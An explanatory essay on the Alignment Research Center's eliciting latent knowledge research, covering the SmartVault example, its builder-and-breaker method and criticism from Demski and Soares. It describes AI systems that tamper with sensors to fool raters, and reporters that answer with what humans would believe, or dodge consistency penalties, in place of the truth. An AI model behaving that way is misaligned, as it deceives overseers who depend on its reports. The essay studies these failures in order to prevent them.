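# How the Alignment Research Center has defined success, from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic explanations

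## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. In its first technical report, from December 2021, ARC set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows about the world even where people cannot check the answer. ARC set a strict standard for solving this problem. It adopted several other standards of success over the next five years, as its research moved from ELK towards explaining how neural networks produce their outputs.

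Paul Christiano, who had managed the alignment team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Announcing the alignment research center*, dated 27 April, Christiano (2021) described a new non-profit where he was already working full-time. A few days later, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he explained that he had left OpenAI largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. He has since left ARC and come back to run it. *ARC is hiring!*, a notice for a hiring round in early 2022, lists two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and describes the aim as alignment strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up their models and however those models turned out to work inside. Christiano and Xu wrote the ELK report with Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2026 ARC's home page still referred readers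 to that report for the group's wider agenda and its method.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores the problem using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI operates the actuators because no person could coordinate them well enough to stop a sophisticated thief.

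The core of this AI is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor, and the system executes the one whose forecast footage looks best. People set the standard for "best" by watching and rating forecast clips, and another model learns to imitate their ratings so that the search can run quickly.

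The predictor is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly running it on examples, computing a loss (a number that grows as the outputs stray from the desired ones), and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, so people can see that its forecasts are good without knowing how it arrives at them.

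The SmartVault's weak point is that its ratings depend on footage alone. In Astral Codex Ten's plain-language retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and escapes with the real one. The footage shows a safe diamond, so the rater approves, even though nothing in the system has malfunctioned. The same failure could happen without a thief, since the search might find a plan that tampers with the camera. Actions that falsify the footage score as highly as actions that protect the diamond, and many of the plans are too complicated for a person to tell which kind they contain by reading the list of actions.

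One could install more cameras or point them at each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but refuse to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat any fixed set of sensors. They also see it as a bad sign if people have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They do not want to assume that developers will avoid building such systems, because somebody will have a strong incentive to search over incomprehensible plans if doing so works very well. The diamond stands for whatever people care about, and the camera for whatever evidence they have. Footage of people who look safe and happy, for example, might show those people, actors, or a moving picture in front of the lens.

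The situation is more hopeful than an ordinary theft because the missing fact is probably represented inside the predictor. In one of the report's variants, the thief puts up a fake screen, which rips long after the theft. A predictor that correctly forecasts the rip must have inferred somewhere in its computation that a screen stands between the camera and the pedestal. In ELK, "knowledge" roughly means that some feature of the computation reliably tracks a fact about the world, and that the predictor forecasts better as a result. The knowledge is latent because the predictor outputs only footage, which doesn't show the fact.

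### The direct translator and the human simulator

ARC's idea was to ask the predictor. The report adds a second output branch, or "head", to the network. The original head turns the predictor's internal picture of events into footage. The new head, called the reporter, uses the same picture to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were honest, a rater could reject the photograph plan because of a single "no", without understanding how the tampering worked. ARC limited the goal to straightforward questions like this one, which have an unambiguous right answer that the model knows.

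The reporter needs training too, and the obvious method starts with cases that people understand. A weak AI runs the vault, so viewers can follow everything that happens and any tampering is clumsy enough to notice. Researchers have people answer questions about these episodes, train the reporter to match their answers, and hope that it will still answer honestly about episodes that nobody can follow.

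To show what else this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the predictor and the human viewer each reason with a different Bayes net, a probabilistic model drawn as a diagram. Each node stands for a variable, such as the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and every node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. To make an inference, one fixes the values of the observed nodes and computes how likely the possible values of the others are. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The human might have a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

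ARC wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which converts the values the predictor has computed into values for the human's nodes. To locate the diamond, the translator searches the points in space for the one that holds it, sets the human's node to match, and answers from that node. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

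The unwanted reporter is the human simulator. It uses only what a viewer would have (the opening footage, the list of actions and the forecast footage) and ignores everything else the predictor has computed. It then answers with what a person would conclude from that evidence. In the photograph case, the predictor's nodes represent the diamond as being in the thief's bag, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator answers that it is still on the pedestal, because a person would see a diamond in the forecast footage and believe it safe.

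*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that real networks are messier than Bayes nets. It argues that a network might still do at least some of its reasoning like a Bayes net, and that it would be strange for a training method to produce honest reporters for messy predictors but dishonest ones for tidy predictors. That seems right, though it leaves open how often gradient descent would actually produce a human simulator.

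### Why labelled examples cannot tell them apart

The table below sets the two reporters side by side on the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens in the vault | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens, then takes it | It is gone | No | No |
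| A thief tapes up a perfect photograph unnoticed, then takes it | It is there | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, and the labelers cannot label that row correctly for the training set because they believe the diamond is there. On every episode that people judge correctly, their beliefs match the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Nothing in the data leads gradient descent to one reporter over the other, and adding more examples of the same kind does not change this.

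Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that people label a thousand episodes and fail to notice tampering in one of them. The direct translator disagrees with that label, which increases its loss, while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a perfect score. In the report's words, the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since each label records a person's judgement of a video. Christiano made the same point in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he said that a model that learns from human labels of cats and dogs may end up answering whether a human thinks there is a cat.

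Christiano had drawn much the same contrast before the report, in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. In that post, the good outcome is the "intended policy" of answering honestly to the best of the model's ability, and the bad one is the "instrumental policy" of saying whatever earns a low loss. The post gives a serious reason for hope, which is that there may be some simple way to translate from a model's picture of the world into language. Honest answering would then be a natural thing for training to find. Christiano's impression was that many optimists among machine-learning researchers were counting on something like this. He gave label errors as one reason for doubt. Another was that an AI whose main task already involves predicting people has most of the machinery for the instrumental policy, but may have to build the machinery for translation from scratch.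 These arguments don't settle what a given network would learn, but for ARC the possibility that it would learn to be a human simulator was enough to count against the method.

If the data cannot distinguish the two reporters, training needs another way to favour the direct translator. The standard tool is a regularizer, a penalty added to the loss for some property of the model other than its answers, such as its complexity or the amount of computation it uses. Gradient descent then minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty, so between reporters that answer equally well, it should favour the one with the smaller penalty. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, which only needs to look up facts that the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks. Much of the ELK report consists of attempts to find a penalty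 that reliably favours the direct translator.

### Neither experiments nor proofs

Suppose somebody proposes such a penalty. It is not obvious how ARC could find out whether it works.

In most of machine learning, one would measure the trained reporter's error rate by random sampling: running it on randomly drawn inputs and taking the average result as an estimate for all inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup> have an even number of prime factors. One picks some of the numbers at random, factors them, and calculates the share that qualifies. The usual measure of such an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, which is the squared gap between estimate and truth, averaged over many repetitions of the procedure. For independent samples, this equals the variance of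 a single result divided by the number of samples. About half the numbers qualify, so the variance is about 1/4, and ten thousand samples give a mean squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point.

Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare events, a weakness that the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) later made central to the group's research. If undetectable tampering occurs in one episode in a million, a sample of a thousand random episodes will miss it about 999 times out of 1,000, and the estimate will be zero. ELK faces a worse obstacle: even when a sample does include the perfect photograph, the person marking the reporter's answer has seen only the footage, and will mark the human simulator right and the direct translator wrong.

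An experimenter could stage tampering and keep a private record of what really happened. But ARC thought the systems of 2021 were too weak to show the form of the problem that worried it. It also feared that a method that passed its tests at one level of capability might fail soon after models outgrew that level, leaving little time to find another.

It was not possible to prove that a training method yields honest reporters either, because a proof would need a definition of what it is for a network to know something, and the report has none. The report offers informal criteria, leaves the final decision to human judgement, and says that a formal definition is unlikely before somebody solves the problem.

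Christiano and colleagues reported that many machine-learning researchers distrusted theoretical work on alignment because of this lack of feedback. They shared many of these concerns themselves, and thought it very hard to make robust progress without something resembling experiment or proof. This was a practical difficulty for Christiano, who told AXRP that he had spent years mostly writing code and now stared at whiteboards, checking a list of candidate training objectives against a list of hard cases. A flawed objective on a whiteboard doesn't show the signs of failure that code usually does. Without a rule fixed in advance, two or three people could go on patching a favourite idea indefinitely, or drop a good one on a hunch. ARC's rule was that a proposal fails as soon as anyone can describe a coherent case in which it breaks. A footnote to the report gives this method a role close to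 that of proof in theoretical fields and experiment in empirical ones.

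## The 2021 standard: no counterexample found

ARC applied this rule by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way of training an honest reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a case in which the training produces a dishonest one. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues write both parts themselves. They present the game as a specialised version of a method that Christiano had already described in a blog post, and they divide each round into five steps:

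1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, meaning a description of how the predictor and the human labelers might work, in which the strategy could fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario does not hold together, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

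If the builder wins this last argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. But ARC often let the builder first revise the description of the good reporter, for example by borrowing an idea from the bad one.

### The baseline round

In the report's opening round, the builder proposes the obvious method from the SmartVault example, training the reporter on episodes that people understand. The breaker then chooses a test case. The breaker doesn't have to describe a whole world, because most facts about it, such as who will be president in 2024 (the report's example), don't affect whether the strategy works. The two details that matter here are how the predictor makes its forecasts and how the labelers reach their answers. The breaker stipulates that both use Bayes nets, but different ones.

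The builder replies that the strategy should produce the direct translator. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit they cannot say exactly how the predictor's nodes should translate into human ones, or even why a translation should exist. They think the game can still work as long as the breaker sticks to cases where the right translation is clear, such as looking up where the diamond is. The breaker answers that the strategy might produce the human simulator instead.

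That leaves the builder with two possible defences. The first is that the test case is unrealistic, because neither brains nor neural networks are tidy Bayes nets. But the scenario only has to be logically consistent and physically possible. A predictor that uses a Bayes net is both, so the strategy has to work for it, however unlikely it is. The second defence is that training would find the direct translator anyway. Both reporters fit every correct label equally well, so the builder has no argument for this and loses.

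The strategy fails because nobody can say why gradient descent wouldn't find the human simulator. The breaker doesn't have to show that it would, because the burden of proof is on the builder throughout. That burden can be hard to meet. Later in the report, for example, the breaker supposes that gradient descent can learn things about the world that people could discover only with far more resources. A builder could rebut this by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. The report treats this as a legitimate response, but says there is no obvious way to show it if the breaker answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn a fact by a particular method.

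Most rounds stay informal. The builder usually begins with a rough idea that could lead to many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. The builder fills in more details only when this proves difficult. To prevent hand-waving, ARC requires that either player be able to make any vague step more precise if the other asks. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect it could be formalised. If nobody can make a vague counterexample more precise, that is a sign that their intuitions have misled them. The report is most precise in an appendix on the Game of Life, a simple grid world with exact rules, where it is clear what the direct translator should do.

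### What counts as a counterexample

According to Christiano and colleagues, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A wrong answer alone is not enough, because the reporter may be wrong because the predictor is wrong too, and ELK does not require the reporter to know more than the predictor.

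One sufficient sign of understanding is that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what their words mean. A model that can predict human sentences about "diamond" and "still in the room" has what it needs to understand whether the diamond is still in the room. The clearest evidence that a model knows an event happened is that it correctly predicts the event's observable consequences while reporting that the event did not happen. If it predicts footage of a diamond because it predicts a convincing fake, it very probably represents the real diamond as gone.

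An answer is unambiguously wrong only if it concerns something concrete, in a situation that is a typical example of its kind. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the original has plainly committed an undetected robbery. The report contrasts this with someone who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years. A breaker could not use the second case as a counterexample, because people might reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same diamond.

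ARC calls this restricted problem the "narrow" version of ELK. It excludes more than borderline uses of words. In one of the report's examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. A narrow reporter may attribute the answer to chance, since people have no better account of how anyone picks a random number. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, people can explain Bob's answer of "Paris" by saying that he learned it and remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the word itself, a reporter that says he learned it in school is unambiguously wrong. The reporter does not have to explain the machines, as long as it avoids endorsing the ordinary explanation when it is false.

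Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for keeping to the narrow version. First, it is the natural place to begin, because every approach they knew of failed on plain cases and there was no need to argue about hard ones. Second, they think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems can keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. And once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so an overseer could tell that a plan was bad without knowing the right answer. This second reason is much more speculative, because it relies on people's future selves making good decisions and on its being fairly easy to keep them safe in the meantime.

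### The formal problem statement

An appendix to the report states the problem for any model, not just the one in the vault example. It starts from an architecture M<sub>θ</sub> with parameters θ, a loss function ℒ(M<sub>θ</sub>), and an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters θ* with a low loss. Christiano and colleagues call this the unaligned benchmark, because it is what developers would train if they ignored ELK. The loss might measure how well the model predicts video or acts in some environment.

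A solution supplies a modified architecture with the same inputs and outputs, which can also answer a question Q in ordinary language after producing its other outputs. It must come with a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation to the original. If M<sup>+</sup> is the trained result, the solution succeeds when:

1. M<sup>+</sup> runs in similar time to the benchmark M<sub>θ*</sub>;
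2. M<sup>+</sup> has a similar loss to the benchmark when nobody asks it a question;
3. M<sup>+</sup>, when asked Q, gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

The requirements on computation and loss rule out impractical ways of making a reporter honest. One could attach the reporter to a predictor so simple that people understood all of it, but such a predictor would be too weak to run the vault. One could also use a thousand times more computation in training, but a developer in a hurry would skip this and deploy the benchmark. ARC wanted to remove the incentive to take that risk, so it required that honesty add little computation and barely weaken the predictor.

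The rest of the standard depends on what "know" means. Christiano and colleagues list features that, taken together, would strongly suggest that a model knew its answer was the worse one, but they don't formally define the word. To see how the list applies to the perfect photograph from the SmartVault, suppose that a flat print catches the light a little differently from a real stone, by too little for a viewer to notice, and that a good predictor gets those pixels right. The reporter answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is in the room.

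| What the breaker should be able to point to | In the photograph case |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about some real thing, both here and in the training examples | Where the diamond is |
| The two answers are very different | "Yes" and "no" |
| The real thing has observable effects that people roughly understand | A diamond in the room normally shows up on camera |
| The model understands how people talk about it, and would answer correctly where they could tell | It can predict what people say about missing diamonds |
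| The best output depends on the real thing | A print and a stone call for slightly different pixels |
| Some feature of the computation reliably tracks the real thing, and lowers the loss by doing so | Part of the network tracks where the diamond is, which improves its forecasts |
| On this input, that feature gives the model a much lower loss than it would have had if its stated answer were true | The forecast fits a room with a print in it much better than a room with a diamond |

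The last three rows best distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess because they tie the fact to the model's success at its main task. They also limit the counterexamples a breaker can use. If the print left no trace in the footage, the forecast might not depend on where the diamond was, and it would be harder to argue that the model knew.

Christiano and colleagues treat these features as neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge. They allow that a breaker might produce a case with all seven in which the model still did not seem to know the better answer. The builder would then try to argue the point, and human judgement would settle it. The authors call this unsatisfying but think it does little harm for now, because existing approaches fail in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. They say ARC will have made significant progress by the time people are arguing over whether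 a model "really knew".

### Why ARC aimed at the worst case

The builder loses if there is a single bad case, even one that nobody expects to arise. ARC was this strict mainly because it feared that a method that had passed its tests would soon fail as models improved. For example, a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could quickly stop working once models surpass people in some important field.

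Christiano and colleagues also argue that the worst case might be easier to work on. If a strategy has to succeed for every coherent predictor, a researcher can test it against the simplest one that makes it fail, without waiting for experiments on large, messy networks. The researcher can reject many strategies at a whiteboard in the time it takes to implement one. And if any strategy can meet this harder goal, aiming for it greatly reduces the number of ideas worth considering.

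They hoped the game would end in one of two ways, either of which would count as a result without proving a theorem. The builder might find a strategy that appears to work on paper, which researchers could then start testing in practice. Or the breaker might find a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible.

The report claims that the work has some value even if the game never ends. It observes that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to expect one of two things. Some expect ELK to be easy in practice. Others expect to get by with weaker systems, using techniques that break tasks into pieces people can check, until those systems help find something better. With a list of ways the best strategies could fail, the first group would know what to measure, and the second would know how far to trust their techniques.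 This seems to me the most secure part of the argument, because it requires good counterexamples but doesn't require that a worst-case solution exist.

### Objections to the standard

A sound counterexample rules out a strategy permanently, but failing to find one doesn't show that the strategy is safe, because the people looking may have stopped too early. Christiano and colleagues claim only that a successful strategy "appears to work on paper". They chose to consider the worst case because tests on existing models might give no warning of later failure. Yet a strategy that survived the game would go on to those same tests, and the only additional assurance would be that some capable people had failed to break it.

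*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), by Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also works on alignment theory, defends a version of the game that partly addresses this problem. The builder has to construct a positive argument for safety. The builder should state the assumptions, make as few as possible, keep each one plausible, reason soundly from them, and arrive at a guarantee worth having. The breaker can attack an assumption or point out a hole in the reasoning.

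Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions could fail before no argument was left. If three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions, any one assumption can fail and one argument will still hold, so the safety margin is one. A strategy that survived this version of the game would come with reasons that outsiders could check, whereas in the ELK report the builder argues only against the breaker's latest test case.

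The standard also had no independent referee and no formal definition of the property in dispute. The same three people who wrote the report proposed the strategies, attacked them and decided which side won. They could miss a flaw in an idea they liked, or discard a good idea because of a scenario that hid a contradiction. Demski plays down the conflict of interest by treating the game as cooperative. In his view, builder and breaker both want a plan that works, and each is responsible for avoiding a different kind of mistake. A good breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible, so fussy technical objections are encouraging because they suggest the breaker couldn't defeat the whole plan.

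That fairly describes how good colleagues work, but colleagues can share a blind spot. ARC guarded against this by keeping to failures so plain that the choice of judge hardly matters, and by requiring precision whenever someone asked for it. This works well for the baseline round, where any reader can follow the counterexample and see that it succeeds. It would work less well for a strategy with no plain failures, where the verdict would matter most. In the report, ARC invited other people to play, and it opened the game to outside proposals in early 2022.

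The most contentious feature of the standard is that unlikely cases count in full. The builder may call a scenario implausible if it contradicts itself or something known about the world, but not because it is improbable. The report relaxes the standard in one place, so that the "worst case" covers how a model might think but not everything that might go wrong in training it. It mostly assumes that the training labels contain no errors, even though errors favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that there are plausible ways to reduce errors to zero and that the problem is hard enough without them.

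A commenter on Demski's post objected that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter gave the example of a network that has so far only learned to predict and imitate. Such a network might well not model its own training process in detail, in which case ordinary reward training could give it the intended goal. But if a breaker points out that the network might model its training, the researcher gives up on ordinary methods without finding out when this would happen. Demski answered that the builder is free to reply with conjectures like the commenter's, and suspected that the problem was players who treat every counterexample as decisive.

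Demski can say this because the post allows for a probabilistic version of the game, in which the builder argues that failure is unlikely under stated assumptions. Under ARC's rules, every sound counterexample is decisive. ARC and the commenter agree that this shrinks the search, which ARC lists as an advantage. Who is right depends mainly on whether a worst-case solution exists. If one does, the strict rule saves a great deal of time, but otherwise it leads researchers away from methods that would have worked on the networks people actually build.

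Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, made a more sweeping criticism in July 2022. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) surveys a series of research plans and concludes that most of them do not address the central problem. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to carry over to many new domains while its alignment does not. He discusses ELK through a dialogue with an imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, because Christiano was on holiday when Soares last tried to understand the proposal. Soares warns that the imaginary speakers may misrepresent the real ones.

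The imaginary Greenblatt suggests training a reporter alongside the AI, so that it can give warning as soon as the AI starts to consider deception. Soares replies that the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as most human knowledge of technology came through culture rather than genes. The AI might also develop concepts that the reporter cannot follow. Soares compares this to scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution, with tools that work well on the visual cortex but fail when one species invents abstract mathematics. A reporter able to keep up would have to be so capable that somebody would need to keep it honest too, so on this view the plan is "assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

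The ELK report had already considered part of this. Christiano and colleagues tentatively divided ELK into two difficulties: ontology identification, or matching the predictor's concepts to human ones, and learned optimisation, where the predictor runs a search or learning process that gradient descent did not directly shape. They had a rough hope of handling learned optimisation by applying ELK again to the inner process. They devoted most of the report to ontology identification, but did not know whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They also warned that research which assumes one of these problems is solved is likely to miss the key difficulties that fall between them, and Soares could reasonably say that this had happened.

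But Soares's objection is not yet a counterexample in ARC's sense. He describes a kind of failure without specifying what the AI computes after the left turn, or why a particular training strategy would then produce a reporter that gives a false answer. If a breaker filled in those details, ARC's rules would require the builder to respond. The underlying disagreement is about whether a danger that nobody can yet describe in detail should count against a plan. Under ARC's standard it does not, which keeps the game from stalling on vague worries but also means ignoring any real danger that people can sense before they can describe it.

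### The forecasts of December 2021

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues wrote that they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. They saw little reason to think they were stuck. They had at first supposed that the core of the problem was finding any loss function that preferred the direct translator to the human simulator, but several of their ideas now seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem. They were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than a collection of technical ones.

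The authors held different views on the odds, and the report gives only Christiano's estimates. He saw perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture of the problem. The 25% figure is compatible with the general optimism, since "major" progress is more than "significant" progress, but the report does not specify how to tell the two apart or who would decide whether either had occurred.

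The 50% estimate is even harder to check because it concerns whether a solution exists, not whether anyone will find one, and it has no deadline. A strategy that worked on paper would count in its favour, and a test case that defeated every known idea would count against it. If the search stopped with some strategies broken and others untried, it would still be unknown whether a solution exists.

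## How proposals fared in the report and the 2022 contest

After the baseline round, Christiano and colleagues test eight more strategies in the builder and breaker game. Three try to improve the training data, and five add a penalty to the loss. The breaker wins every round, but the researchers trust some of the winning counterexamples much more than others. In early 2022, ARC opened the game to the public and offered cash prizes for strategies that its existing counterexamples could not defeat.

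### Better training data

The baseline failed because its labels came from people who had only watched the footage. Labels from someone who knew more might favour the direct translator, so the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault's actuators, try to fool other people who are watching, and write the labels.

Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan that exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer gives wrong answers in training, which raises its loss.

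The breaker responds with a better human simulator. The operator's plan uses only ideas that a person could have, so a reporter could check all hundred vulnerabilities and find number 9 by searching the human Bayes net more thoroughly than any observer does. Perfect inference would take too much computation, but the reporter only has to do the best it can. It then gets a label wrong only when the predictor has missed the tampering, and the direct translator gets those labels wrong too. After training, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory using physics that no person understands, and this reporter would not mention it.

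If the problem is that people don't understand enough, AI assistants could teach them more. Researchers have proposed training such assistants by methods like debate and iterated amplification, which break hard tasks into pieces that people can check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. An operator with assistants could then carry out and correctly label attacks that the original human Bayes net doesn't include, so a reporter that used only that net would fail in training.

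The breaker answers that gradient descent may take less compute to learn something than science does. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train. ELK allows only a little extra training compute for honesty. The assistants may therefore use up this extra compute before people have learned everything the predictor knows, and a reporter that reasons with the best human understanding reached by then will miss any tampering that this understanding doesn't cover.

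This counterexample depends on how much computation is available, which readers asked about in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement. In reply, ARC guessed that better human understanding would not be enough even with unlimited computation, although the counterexamples got weirder. It also said it knew of no solution for very capable systems that was "merely very computationally expensive".

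The builder's last data strategy, imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to help improve people's understanding. A model learns how people would make predictions after changing their Bayes net, and a search picks the change that gives the best predictions. People then use the improved net to run the vault and label what happens. If this works as its proponents hope, people learn whatever gradient descent could have learned at the same cost.

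But the best net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage extremely well and still be unable to use it to work out where the diamond was. The report calls this ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of basic concepts a person or model uses to represent the world.

### Ontology mismatch

The standard example is a person who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but unlikely. An AI might also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from unfamiliar principles of sociology without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messier cases. Large language models already contain computations that nobody can recognise as concepts, and some may have no short explanation.

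In all these cases ARC assumes that a correct translation exists, because both models describe the same world, and that a capable AI could find it fairly easily. The difficulty is that training may not give the AI an incentive to find it.

The report compares the situation to aliens handing people the code of the simulation they live in. Discovering the code through science might have taken tens of thousands of years. Finding the part that corresponds to a chair might take only a few years, since people could run the code and watch, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. This gives the builder some hope. However, ARC wanted a description of how people would recognise the right match for any Bayes net, but had none. A naive search for a match could find the human simulator again.

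One reader of the contest announcement suggested forcing the predictor to use human concepts from the start. Someone replied in the thread that this could make the predictor much weaker, in which case developers who skipped it would have the better system. Changing the reporter is a smaller disadvantage. If training the reporter takes 10% as much computation as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's computation only raises the figure to 20%. The builder's remaining strategies therefore leave the predictor unchanged.

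### Penalties on the reporter

A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator as long as translation is simple. The breaker responds with a larger predictor. The human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human Bayes net, but the translator may have to get from fields to atoms to molecules to people before it can count the people in a room. The appendix on the Game of Life gives a more exact version, in which people know about objects such as gliders while the predictor tracks individual cells. The translator has to store each object's pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The rules for how the objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

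A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat, because the translator only looks facts up, while the human simulator has to reason through the whole human Bayes net to answer even one question. If the predictor's net has 10<sup>13</sup> nodes, lookups might be slow too. But the human simulator's work may also grow as it tries to make better inferences, and the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The breaker therefore also has to assume that the training cases never require very hard reasoning from the human simulator. Some problems, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, are certainly hard, but the translator would fail on those too. Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, because they cannot rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage in speed.

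The builder's next penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The forecast footage comes last, or furthest "downstream", after the events that cause it. The reporter can choose which of the predictor's results to read, but the penalty counts all the computation that produced them, as well as the reporter's own. In the case of the thief whose fake screen rips long after the theft, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show on camera.

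To defeat this, the breaker describes a thief who disables the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, whether or not the thief takes it. A reporter can save computation by stopping once it establishes either that the diamond is there or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, gradient descent may learn it.

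A translator also differs in that it works with only one particular predictor. It might look for a diamond in the room by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would produce gibberish with a different predictor. The human simulator reads only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. The builder therefore penalises reporters that work with many predictors. The breaker responds with a reporter that stores a description of the right predictor, checks for a match, and outputs nonsense if it finds any other. This check adds very little to the reporter when the predictor is easy to describe, as a simulation of simple physical laws would be, however many atoms it contained.

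### A consistency check in numbers

The last penalty is for answers that look reasonable one at a time but not together. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robber who will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. The vault succeeds in 1% of episodes, and in another 1% it tampers with the sensors so that the diamond appears safe. The diamond appears safe in about 2% of episodes overall.

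Now suppose that some plans have a property X, such as reading the same location in memory over and over, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor knows that tampering follows in 49% of these episodes. People can see that a plan has property X but don't know that it matters, so they still expect tampering 1% of the time. The two reporters then give these answers over many episodes with property X:

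| Answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| There was tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | about 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | less than 1% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The human simulator's figures come from how people explain what they see. In about half of these episodes the diamond appears safe. People think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so they attribute half of those episodes to each. They rarely infer both, because either is enough to explain the footage. In the human simulator's answers, tampering and safety therefore occur together far less often than they would by chance, while in the translator's answers they are unrelated. This correlation is visible only across many episodes, but penalising it would favour the translator.

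The breaker's reporter starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations of this kind, and adjusts its answers to remove them. Adjusting the answers in the right direction requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. Running the whole predictor many times to get that information could take longer than honest translation, so the breaker supposes that a model of intermediate size exists. If the human Bayes net has size N and the predictor has size 10<sup>12</sup> × N, a model of size 2N might identify enough of people's mistakes, and the reporter could run it many times with a tiny fraction of the computation that translation requires.

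"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also gives a general reason to expect that such cheating is possible. If no false story could pass every consistency check, consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth, yet people seem to need other principles too, such as a preference for simple theories. The report describes its case against the penalty as "very far from watertight" and says it is quite possible that some consistency check would give honest translation a large advantage.

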